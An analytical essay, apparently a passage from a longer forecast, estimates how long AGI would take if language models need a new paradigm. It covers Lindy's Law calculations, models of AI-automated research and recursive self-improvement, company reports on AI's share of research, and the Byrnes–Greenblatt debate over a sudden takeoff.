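LeCun is nearly certain of case C, so his overall forecast is almost the same as his forecast for that case. Patel's is harder to classify. Replying to his essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that models fall short of human learners only in degree. In his view, they are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but are improving on both counts. If Greenblatt is right, known methods might reach Patel's milestone, and the 2032 date covers case B as well as case C. LeCun and Sutskever are also raising money for alternatives,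 which gives them a reason for optimism apart from the evidence.

### Scott Alexander's calculation

In a post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander predicts only "a few months of confusion" if scaling fails. For readers who doubt that, he also offers a calculation based on how long ago the last comparable advance was. He dates transformers, the network design behind today's language models, to 2017 and modern deep learning to 2010.

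He then applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that processes one knows nothing about tend to last about as long again as they already have. He explains this in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* with a geyser. A visitor who reads on a sign that the geyser last erupted ten minutes ago is quite likely to see another eruption within the hour. If the last eruption was 100,000 years ago, seeing one that soon is very unlikely, because the visitor would have to have arrived at the very end of an enormous wait.

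The same reasoning gives a formula. Suppose the last advance was *a* years ago, and treat today as a random moment between that advance and the next. The share of the wait that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The next advance takes more than *t* further years only if that share is less than a ÷ (a + t), so

P(wait longer than t years) = a ÷ (a + t).

This equals one half when t = a, so the median wait is the time already elapsed. It equals three-quarters when t = a/3, which is the 25th percentile, and one quarter when t = 3a, which is the 75th.

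| Last comparable advance | Years ago | 25% chance within | 50% within | 75% within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformers (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander concludes from the second and third rows that even someone who thinks AGI needs another advance as big as deep learning should put a 25% chance on getting it within about five years. He adds that this is roughly when people who trust language models expect AGI anyway.

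But that comparison sets Alexander's 25th percentile against other people's central estimates, and his own medians are 9 and 16 years. The calculation is a good argument against ruling out AGI in the early 2030s, but it still implies that a substantial delay is more likely than not. Alexander also calls Lindy's Law "a useful upper bound". That description is generous, because the formula leaves a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years, and the chance of a very long wait falls so slowly that the formula has no finite average.

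### How far to trust it

The result depends mostly on what counts as a comparable advance. Reasoning models don't count as a new paradigm, though they changed the trend in 2024, and counting from them makes the next advance due in 2028. Transformers are a better comparison, and would suit the view of LeCun, who expects AGI to come from deep learning but not from language models. Marcus wants something further from current methods, so the row for deep learning fits his view better.

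The exact starting date matters less. Transformers combined several earlier ideas, including attention, which lets a network pick out the relevant parts of its input. Researchers introduced attention in 2014, and counting from then raises the median from 9 years to 12. Counting from GPT-1, which established pretraining on text followed by further training, lowers it to 8.

Lindy's Law can be far off at any given moment. Alexander's list has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer neural network of 1967 and deep learning. In 1972, the law would have given a median wait of 5 years, but the actual wait was 38. In 2009, it would have given 42 years, but the actual wait was one. The law is meant for people with no other information, and AI researchers do have other information.

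For one thing, they know that the field has grown. Suppose the number of researchers has risen by 20% a year since 2017 and will keep doing so, and that each advance takes a certain number of researcher-years. Most of the work since transformers would then be recent, and the field would do as much work again in a little over three years instead of nine. Alexander replies that discoveries usually get harder as a field grows and that the two effects roughly cancel out, which brings the median back to nine years. He suspects that AI will beat that average because its workforce has grown unusually fast and AI systems will soon join it.

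More people are also looking for alternatives than his post suggests. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count of 29 new research labs that together raised $23 billion in two years. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. Some of the labs are improving or adapting language models, so only part of the money goes to new paradigms. Even so, if language models stalled, the search for a replacement would already be under way.

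The missing idea may already exist. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* described claims that SSI had built a model that updates its own weights while reading a document. The claims came from investors and unnamed testers, so they are poor evidence. But a breakthrough can go unrecognized at first, and most people in 2017 didn't see transformers as the start of a new era. LeCun published the plan behind his current approach in 2022, and if he is right, the new method has already been invented and only needs to be developed.

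The biggest reason to expect a longer wait is that AGI may need more than one advance. Suppose the chance of a transformer-sized advance is a constant 7.4% a year, which gives the same nine-year median. If AGI needs two and the second builds on the first, the median wait is 22 years. If separate teams can look for both at once, it is 16 years. With a constant yearly chance, the probability of still waiting for a single advance after 50 years is about 2%, compared with 15% under Lindy's Law.

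### From invention to full use

A new method also takes time to develop. Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT more than five years later, in November 2022. Alexander argues that most of this time went into scaling up, and that the field won't have to repeat it. Someone who invents a better method in 2030 could train it in data centres that already exist.

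Greenblatt's reply to Patel suggests how much computing power would already be available to a new method. He estimates that a human lifetime takes about 3 × 10²³ FLOP of computation, and he expects training runs to reach 10²⁷ FLOP soon. A method that learned as efficiently as a brain could then get the equivalent of more than 3,000 lifetimes of learning from a single run. He also warns that such learning might take far more computation per example in a machine than in a brain.

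Small labs can also get chips quickly. SSI has raised about $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia, which invested when SSI had little more than 50 employees and no product. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that SSI will be able to use Nvidia's newest hardware.

Other parts of the lag may not shrink as much. Developers rarely go straight from a small experiment to the largest possible run, because settings that work at one size often fail at another. If they made each run ten times larger than the last, going from 10²² to 10²⁷ FLOP would take five steps. At four months each, the steps would take 20 months, no matter how many chips were available.

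Patel makes a similar point about reasoning models. RL with verifiable rewards seems simple in hindsight, but OpenAI took about a year and a half to get from GPT-4 to the first of these models, even with plenty of money and chips. Some of that time went into finding the right idea rather than scaling it, so the lag itself was shorter, but the example still suggests that a few months would be unusually fast.

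The new method might also run poorly in existing data centres. Transformers spread partly because they can process many tokens at once, which AI chips do well. A method that must learn one step at a time would leave much of that hardware idle, and chips designed for it would take years to develop and manufacture. Methods that learn from experience may also depend on practice that more chips can't speed up.

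A lag of about two years seems a reasonable central guess. It could be one year if the method works well on existing chips, or five or more if it needs new hardware or slow real-world practice.

### How much delay to expect

The table starts from the end of 2026 and adds a two-year lag to the waits calculated above. The last row gives half the weight to a single transformer-sized advance and a quarter to each of the other two assumptions.

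| What AGI needs | 25% chance by | 50% by | 75% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One advance like transformers | 2031 | 2037 | 2055 |
| One advance like deep learning | 2034 | 2044 | 2076 |
| Two like transformers, one after the other | 2041 | 2050 | 2063 |
| Weighted combination | 2033 | 2043 | 2063 |

The combined forecast is probably too late. It leaves out the growth in the number of researchers, the help they may get from AI and the possibility that someone has already found the method. It is also later than most of the doubters' dates, although their forecasts are too few and cover too many different milestones to be worth averaging. A more reasonable forecast for case C might be a 25% chance of AGI by the end of 2032, 50% by 2037 and 75% by 2050. This is a judgement rather than a calculation, but it fits the 15% chance by 2030 used for case C in the earlier worked example.

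Needing a new method would delay AGI by less time than the method takes to develop, because researchers can look for it while language models are still improving. If current methods would otherwise have produced AGI in 2030, needing a new one would delay it by a median of seven years, with a 25% chance of two years or less and a 25% chance of 20 years or more. If current methods would otherwise have taken until 2040, a new method is more likely than not to arrive before then, so needing one might cause no delay.

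Some people who don't doubt language models also give dates this late. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Erdil also sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median is three years later than the median suggested here for case C, but full automation is a more demanding target than AGI.

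## Could today's systems invent the method that replaces them?

The estimates of how long a new paradigm will take mostly assume that people do the research. If AI did much of it, AGI could arrive soon even in case C. AI research consists largely of writing code, running it and measuring the result, which is the kind of work at which RL with verifiable rewards improves models most. Language models could therefore become excellent AI researchers while still learning poorly from experience, and then find a method that learns well from it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes one way this could happen, in which a system optimizing only for benchmark scores might come across an algorithm that learns from few examples and keeps updating its weights after deployment.

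### Patel's objection

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, finds it "super implausible" that today's systems could invent the method that replaces them. People who expect a takeoff within five years have told him that a million copies of an "automated Ilya", named after Ilya Sutskever, will work out how to learn from experience. Patel objects that researchers have been trying to do that for most of a century, and that the copies would have to do it without a child's ability to learn. He thinks adding more copies would not make up for what each one lacks.

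Patel also points out that AI companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. An automated AI researcher doesn't need to make PowerPoint slides, so he infers that the companies expect their models to keep generalising badly. This is the weaker of his arguments, because a company that expected to automate research in three years would still need something to sell until then.

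The main objection is harder to answer. One reply is that a discoverer doesn't need to have the ability it discovers. AlphaGo's engineers couldn't have beaten Lee Sedol at Go, and natural selection produced human learning without being able to learn as a person does. But the engineers were good learners themselves, and natural selection needed an enormous amount of trial and error. These examples show that such a discovery is possible, but not that today's systems could make it with a practical amount of trial and error.

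Another reply is that research can be split into separate tasks, such as proposing a change to a training algorithm, coding it, running a small test and analysing the result. Developers can train a model on each task in advance. A model that learns nothing lasting from one task can still write notes and read them during the next.

Many copies also help if a cheap test can tell good ideas from bad ones. Suppose one proposal in 10,000 works. Testing 30,000 proposals then gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. This would cost $3 million at $100 a test, which a large AI company could easily afford, but $30 billion at $1 million a test. So the argument depends heavily on whether small experiments can identify a better way to learn. Researchers can at least measure the result, for example by giving two systems the same unfamiliar game and comparing how much practice each needs. But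 a method that does better in small experiments may still fail when scaled up.

### When does progress speed itself up?

If AI does AI research, better AI can do more research, but improvements also get harder to find. Eth and Davidson (2025) ask in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* which effect is stronger once AI can do all AI research. They assume a fixed number of chips, so progress has to come from software, which includes algorithms, training data and the tools around a model.

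Suppose that doubling software capability lets the same chips do twice as much research. Let r be the number of times software capability doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of capability then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the AI doing it works twice as fast, so

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2.

Progress speeds up only if r is greater than 1. The table shows the time each doubling takes if the first takes six months.

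| Doubling | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 12 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| Third | 24 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Fourth | 48 months | 6 months | 2.1 months |
| Total for a 16-fold improvement | 7.5 years | 2 years | About 15 months |

When r is 0.5, AI researchers still make progress, but it gradually slows. When r is 2, the formula implies that every later doubling happens within the following five months. That can't happen, so r would have to fall at some point.

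Eth and Davidson think r is probably above 1, because AI software has improved faster than the number of researchers has grown. If so, AI could produce much more capable systems within months on the same chips. However, their evidence comes from a period when researchers also had more computing power every year, which may explain some of the improvement.

Cunningham and colleagues get an r of 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. They also list other estimates of algorithmic progress at the frontier, which range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. Those estimates would imply an r between 0.8 and 2.1 if research effort still tripled each year, so we can't tell from the published data whether progress would speed up or slow down.

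### Is the loop strong enough yet?

AI doesn't do all AI research today, so Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how much each improvement in AI adds to research. They measure capability in ECI points, and their condition for progress that keeps accelerating without more staff or chips is

r × (research gain per ECI point) × (ECI points gained from better algorithms) > 1.

Each 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms adds about 6.5 ECI points. If r is 1, each point would therefore have to make research at least 15% more productive.

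Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower and gave engineers no clear benefit when it came out in February 2025. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% per point, or 60% of what the condition requires. Cunningham's team thinks four times is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain were twofold, it would be 4% per point.

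This suggests that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining, but that conclusion is uncertain. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gain from each point has probably been rising. The threshold also depends on r. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate but above the 4% one.

Rapid progress doesn't show that the threshold has been passed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that more productive research can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying, and that self-amplification can begin before progress visibly accelerates. If companies share their improvements, the field can also cross the threshold even when no single company has.

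### Would there be enough chips for experiments?

AI companies need chips to test ideas as well as to run AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its R&D compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If a company had 100 times as many researchers but the same number of chips, each researcher would have a hundredth as many chips.

How much this slows research depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments. If the amount of research grows with the square root of the number of researchers when chips are fixed, a hundred times as many researchers do only ten times as much research, and progress speeds up only if r is greater than 2. If every idea needs a large experiment, extra researchers add almost nothing. One study tried to measure how far researchers can substitute for chips, but its results were inconclusive.

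Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This is a good answer for small experiments, but developers eventually have to test a method at full scale. A three-month training run also delays the next generation by three months, however good the researchers are. Eth and Davidson expect more efficient training to shorten these runs.

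These limits would slow a new paradigm more than they would slow a small improvement to language models. AI researchers might therefore invent a new paradigm quickly and still face much of the two-year lag estimated earlier.

### What the companies report

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much AI contributes to AI research. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, introduced an index from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI at least collaborates, and none was at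 level 5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to rate work done by AI has its own risk. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how fast research advances. If Claude led many tasks that people would otherwise have skipped, its share could rise a lot without speeding up progress much.

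Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In October, METR estimated that the speed-up was roughly twofold. The difference may reflect a real increase between August and October, or just different judgements. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to read it.

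Faster coding also doesn't speed up everything else. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic by June.

OpenAI makes a claim similar to Anthropic's. In September it said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Such an intern could greatly speed up the testing of new learning methods, but people would still have to decide which ones to test.

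However, forecasts should allow for AI speeding up research substantially before it can do all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking this possibility.

### Can AI find new ideas as well as do the engineering?

AI has become good at the engineering side of research. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models went from succeeding about 20% of the time in 2024 to saturating the benchmark fifteen months later.

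In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the rest of the process. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from the data a model was trained on. The agents had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 for running the model and a separate budget for experiments. One of each paper's authors then graded the result.

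The agents did all the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem, although most colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck. But both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6.

The researchers said the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches, so those ideas weren't the problem. The agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests that couldn't show whether they worked. When an AI reviewer criticised a draft, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the study. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 budget unspent. In a repeat of one experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, although it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

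This supports Patel, because inventing a new way to learn would require this kind of persistence and judgement. But two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the results. Some of the team's core members had also publicly argued that runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon, which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge could have affected the design and interpretation. They couldn't test what was then Anthropic's strongest model, and both companies have released better ones since. It is also unknown how much progress at AI companies depends on open-ended research rather than on steadily improving a score.

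Developers might be able to fix this weakness by using an AI reviewer's verdicts as a reward in training, if AI can judge research reliably. The AI reviewer in this study never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the same problems as the human graders. But Kirgis and colleagues caution that both papers were bad, so they can't tell whether the reviewer recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

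AI systems' research judgement seems to be improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But the comparison covered choosing the next step in an existing project, which is easier than starting a new line of research, and outsiders can't check it.

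If AI keeps helping more with engineering than with ideas, progress may speed up for a while and then slow down. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one ten times cheaper. The total cost falls by 45%, but even making that process free would save only 50%. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and least with designing new architectures. In case C, the work that AI helps with least could matter most.

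### How much could AI shorten the wait?

Suppose finding a new paradigm would take nine years without AI, half spent on engineering and half on working out what to try. Scaling it up would take another two years, for a total of 11.

| Help from AI | Search | Search and scaling up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 years | 11 years |
| Engineering 10 times faster | 5 years | 7 years |
| Engineering 10 times faster, ideas twice as fast | 2.7 years | 4.7 years |

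Even AI that produces no good ideas could save four years in this example. If it also doubled the speed at which researchers find ideas, it would save more than two additional years. AI already provides some of the first kind of help, but there is little evidence that it provides the second. The Superhuman AI Researcher that AI Futures expects in 2027 would have to be good at both.

The 2037 median suggested earlier for case C already allows for some help from AI, so a forecaster shouldn't subtract these savings from it. Someone who expects AI to become good at choosing research directions within a few years should still move the median several years earlier, while someone who agrees with Patel should move it little, if at all.

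## Would a switch to experience-driven learning cause a sudden jump?

A new paradigm could improve AI gradually or cause a sudden jump. The best-known case for a jump comes from Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI at the Astera Institute. In June 2025 he argued that a new method could go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence (AI far better than people at essentially all cognitive work) within two years. He wouldn't rule out this happening within a single training run.

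### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes argues from the human brain that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet. He sees the cortex as roughly one learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units, that starts out knowing nothing. The instructions for building it have to fit into about 25,000 genes, along with those for the rest of the body. The cortex's design has barely changed since people lived on the African savannah, yet it was enough for humans to invent farming, science and rockets.

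He thinks language models don't have it. He accepts a form of the human-data cap, because these models get most of their ability by imitating people. A brain-like system couldn't take that shortcut. When Alice hears Bob say something puzzling, she asks what he means, whereas pretraining makes a language model more likely to repeat Bob's words. Like AlphaZero, a brain-like system would have to start from scratch, and it would have to build up to human understanding.

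Byrnes expects most of the research to come before the method does anything impressive, because any flaw that would stop it from becoming superintelligent would probably also stop it from using language or doing valuable intellectual work. Once it can do those things, he thinks it will need only 0 to 30 more person-years of research to become superintelligent, which is at most about a year for a team of 30. He contrasts this with AI 2027, which estimates that a similar gap will take millions of person-years.

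After that, developers could give the system more neurons, run it faster, make a million copies and let the copies share what they learn. None of this requires the AI to improve its own design, so Byrnes's takeoff doesn't depend on the feedback loop that Eth and Davidson analysed, although that loop could make it even faster.

One objection is that developers could also use speed and copying earlier, to make up for a method that was still worse than a human, so progress through the human range would be gradual. Byrnes replies that a gradual takeoff needs some bottleneck that takes a long time to remove, and he can't see what it would be. That puts the burden of proof on people who expect a gradual takeoff, but it doesn't settle the question. People all have nearly the same learning algorithm, but few do original research, so a system could have the right algorithm and still need a lot of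 work on what it practises and what it tries to achieve.

Byrnes used to say that language models would plateau, but in June 2026 he added a note to his 2023 essay *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* saying that he regretted the word. Chess programs haven't plateaued, since each new version of Stockfish easily beats the last, but nobody expects one to take over the world. Similarly, he thinks language models may keep improving at some things but will always be bad at others, and that this will prevent them from transforming the world.

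His main example is building new ideas on other new ideas for years, as people did when they invented mathematics. In February 2026 he said that millions of language models sealed in a box for thousands of years, with no new human data, could not do this. He admitted that today's models can do more than he would have guessed. The new wording fits the evidence better than "plateau" did but makes his claim harder to test, because better scores in mathematics or programming no longer count against it.

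### How little computation might it need?

Byrnes guesses that a brain-like AGI could run on something like one gaming graphics card, and that training it would take less than a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so his upper limit is 2 × 10²² FLOP. That limit is 50 times less than Cotra's raw estimate for a human upbringing and 500,000 times less than her median for that anchor. In practice, he expects researchers to use at least ten high-end AI chips and to train a system to adult level in a couple of weeks. Ten chips running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each would take about 23 days to reach the limit, which is roughly consistent with his estimate of the training time.

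Memory may be a bigger problem than speed. If the brain has 100 trillion synapses, a fairly low estimate, storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times more than a gaming GPU holds. Byrnes suspects that the brain stores less than a single GPU can, and is nearly certain that it stores less than 1,000 GPUs can. These guesses depend on his theory of what the brain computes, which few people can check.

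But a jump could happen even if the low estimate is wrong. If Byrnes's estimate is a thousand times too low, training would take as much computation as GPT-4, which is still only a twenty-fifth of what the largest run of 2025 used. The estimate matters more for who could build the system. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to afford it. At a thousand times the cost, far fewer companies and governments could.

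### The compute overhang

A compute overhang exists when developers already own far more computing power than a new method has used so far. The overhang was much smaller for the first language models, so companies had to build bigger data centres as the models grew.

In the earlier example, developers scaled a new method from 10²² to 10²⁷ FLOP in 20 months. If they had needed to build the data centres along the way, with computation growing fivefold a year, the same 100,000-fold increase would have taken about seven years. With an overhang, people outside the company might see only the last step of the increase.

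The jump could be even larger if the method's advantage grows with scale, as happened with transformers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) traces the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations the team tested in small experiments accounted for less than a factor of 10, and they estimate that others they didn't test accounted for less than another factor of 10. Most of the gain came from innovations that help more at larger scale, according to the team's summary, *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The biggest was the switch to transformers from an older kind of network.

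Suppose a new method is only as efficient as language models at 10²² FLOP, but its advantage triples with every tenfold increase in computation. At 10²⁷ FLOP it would be 3⁵ = 243 times as efficient. The benefits of transformers arrived gradually because developers could increase computation only gradually. If developers already had the computation to scale up a new method, similar benefits could arrive in under two years, and small experiments would have given little warning. However, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this pattern as only weak evidence that past algorithmic progress is a poor guide to the future.

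Greenblatt estimates that a human lifetime's worth of computation cost about $200,000 in 2025, which many research groups can already afford. He takes this overhang as a reason to think a new method could arrive within ten years. But each year in which nobody finds the method also makes it slightly less likely that it is both simple and needs little computation.

### The case for continuity

In a detailed reply to Byrnes, Greenblatt predicts that takeoff will last between six months and a few years, depending on what one counts as takeoff, with some chance of more like a decade. Most of his reasons don't depend on language models reaching AGI. He expects the first version of any new technology to work badly, and expects AI to reach each level of ability first with a lot of computation and only later with less. If so, a brain-like method would need a large data centre when it first matched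 human ability, and weaker versions would already have attracted attention.

Greenblatt's range overlaps with Byrnes's, so they disagree more about what comes before takeoff than about how long it lasts. Byrnes expects superintelligence to appear in a world much like today's. Greenblatt expects AI to have visibly changed the economy by then, and he counts the huge investment in AI as roughly two-to-one evidence for his view. Evidence of that strength would lower someone's confidence in Byrnes's view from 50% to 33%, or from 90% to 82%. An update of this size seems reasonable, since the money went into language models, which Byrnes regards as a separate technology.

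Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance to the extreme scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 top AI chips goes from unimpressive results to superintelligence in under two weeks. But he gives a 10% chance that, before AI can do all AI research, a new paradigm or other algorithmic advance will suddenly deliver at least two years' worth of ordinary progress, and about a 20% chance that this will happen before superintelligence. He thinks people in AI safety tend to underrate this possibility.

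In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes uses the history of LLMs as evidence about how much refinement a method needs after it first works. He estimates that, apart from the transformer itself and choosing good settings for it, better learning algorithms have made training less than 10 times more efficient since 2018. He concludes that researchers fairly quickly get close to the best a method can do. In July 2026, he cited this work as support for his takeoff argument.

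One of Byrnes's examples is nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It cost $73 to train, about 600 times less than GPT-2 in 2019. By Byrnes's rough estimate, cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better data for 8, better learning algorithms for 5, and code that uses the chips better for 2.5. The last two factors together mean that the first version of the method was 12.5 times less efficient, which is small compared with a 100,000-fold overhang.

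Byrnes says he is far from an expert on training language models, and that one case isn't strong evidence. The estimate also leaves out improvements that aren't efficiency gains. For example, RL for reasoning made models much more capable but arrived seven years after the transformer. If a brain-like method needs even one such addition between its first impressive results and superintelligence, 30 person-years is far too few.

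People who expect continuity also argue that inventors rarely overlook something worth a fortune. Byrnes agrees this is rare, but points to wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the redesigned "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, all of which seem to have been possible years earlier. These examples are weak because nobody was spending billions of dollars a year on better suitcases. His comparison with the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture with a $1 million prize, is better because many able people have searched for a proof, and their failure doesn't show that the proof must be long or complicated.

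### Would progress continue at the same rate?

Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that a new paradigm will most likely start wherever language models stop and continue at the same rate, without a long delay or a jump.

This is hard to reconcile with his point that the data centres are already built, which implies that a new method could scale up much faster than language models did. Both could be true if the new method used up the spare computing power while catching up with language models, and could then grow only as fast as companies bought chips. But there is no particular reason to expect the spare computing power to run out just as the new method reaches the frontier. Even if it did, progress would continue at the old rate only if each increase in computation produced about as much improvement as before.

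Reasoning models offer a recent test. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of capability and checked which best predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up, driven by reasoning models. So this change in training produced a steeper trend, which is more than Alexander predicts and much less than Byrnes does. Reasoning models aren't a new paradigm, so this result is a better guide to case B than to case C.

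### What happened in Go

Byrnes compares language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo. Those programs took decades to get near the level of good human players, partly by relying on human games and rules of thumb. Then the method changed, and by the end of 2017 programs were far better than any human.

Greenblatt replied that this comparison supports his view. He argued that if language models are like the old Go programs, they will automate a substantial part of human work before anything replaces them. The replacement would take a year or two to pass the best humans, and would need far more computation than a small team with a few chips has. Byrnes had already called the comparison imperfect.

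The speed of the rise in Go is also easy to exaggerate. AlphaGo Zero learned quickly, but DeepMind had spent years developing the earlier versions and had much more computing power than most Go programmers. Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes an AI Impacts list of research projects that singles out Go as an important case to check for a jump after adjusting for hardware. If most of the jump disappeared after that adjustment, Go would be a better example of an overhang than of a superior algorithm.

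In Go, a change of method led to rapid progress after decades of slow improvement. General AI may not improve as fast, because business and medicine, unlike Go, have no perfect simulator.

### How good must a new method be before anyone uses it?

Byrnes expects a new method to attract little money or attention until it can do something language models can't. The better language models get, the longer a new method can improve unnoticed, and the more capable it will be when people notice it.

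That alone doesn't produce a jump. Suppose language models gain 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while a new method gains 60. When the new method overtakes them, the trend gets steeper, but the best score doesn't suddenly leap. A leap occurs only because developers train new versions at intervals. If one version falls just short of language models and the next arrives *t* years later, the new version's lead is at most

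lead = (60 − 15) × t.

That is 15 points, or one year of ordinary progress, if versions are four months apart, and 45 points, or three years, if they are a year apart. Developers who test a new method at every scale will therefore see a fairly smooth rise. A developer who goes straight from a small experiment to the largest possible run could see a much bigger jump, although that run is more likely to fail.

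The bar would be lower if the new method could start from a language model. Greenblatt thinks a new paradigm might build on language models even if they aren't enough by themselves, and that any useful way of learning from human data would make progress through the human range more continuous. Byrnes expects imitation to get in the way. He argues that if Alice automatically repeated whatever Bob said, she would find it harder to understand what he meant.

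The experiments described earlier give mixed evidence on whether human data helps. AlphaGo Zero did better without human games, but small chess models that had been trained on more human games gained more from RL. Neither experiment tested a brain-like learner. Even if Byrnes is right about how such a system should learn, it could still read everything people have written, and a language model could set its exercises and explain the answers.

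AI can also become useful suddenly even when its ability improves smoothly. Suppose a person does a task for $100, and checking the result costs $20. An AI that does the task for $1 but needs checking brings the cost down to $21. Further improvements hardly change that until the AI is reliable enough to work unchecked, when the cost drops to $1. A method that gradually gets better at learning on the job could therefore transform employment quite abruptly.

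### How often do technologies jump?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looks for sudden jumps in the history of technology. It measures the size of a jump as the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years it actually took. For example, if a measure had been rising by two units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, that would be 100 years of progress in five, or a discontinuity of 95 years.

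The researchers examined 38 trends and found ten events that clearly produced a jump equal to more than a century of progress. About 32% of the trends contained at least one such jump. The table gives examples of trends with and without one.

| Change | Measure | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 years |
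| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 years |
| AlexNet, an early deep learning system, 2012 | Errors in image recognition | Under 10 years |
| Optical fibre | Data rate × distance | Under 10 years |
| Penicillin | US deaths from syphilis | Under 10 years |

On average, a trend had a clear jump of more than a century's worth of progress about once every thousand years, or roughly a 1% chance per decade. AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its results as a loose upper limit for similar technologies.

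That 1% doesn't apply directly to case C, because it averages over long periods in which nobody changed the method, while case C assumes that a major change is coming. A more relevant figure would be how often a major change produces a jump. The table shows that some did and others didn't, but AI Impacts didn't select its cases in a way that would give a reliable percentage.

A century is also far too high a threshold for AI. A jump equal to five years of progress at the recent rate would be enormous, and might cover much of the distance from AGI to superintelligence, but it wouldn't count as a discontinuity even by AI Impacts' lower threshold of ten years. AlexNet is therefore only weak evidence for continuity, since AI Impacts ruled out only a jump of more than ten years and had just two years of earlier competition results for comparison.

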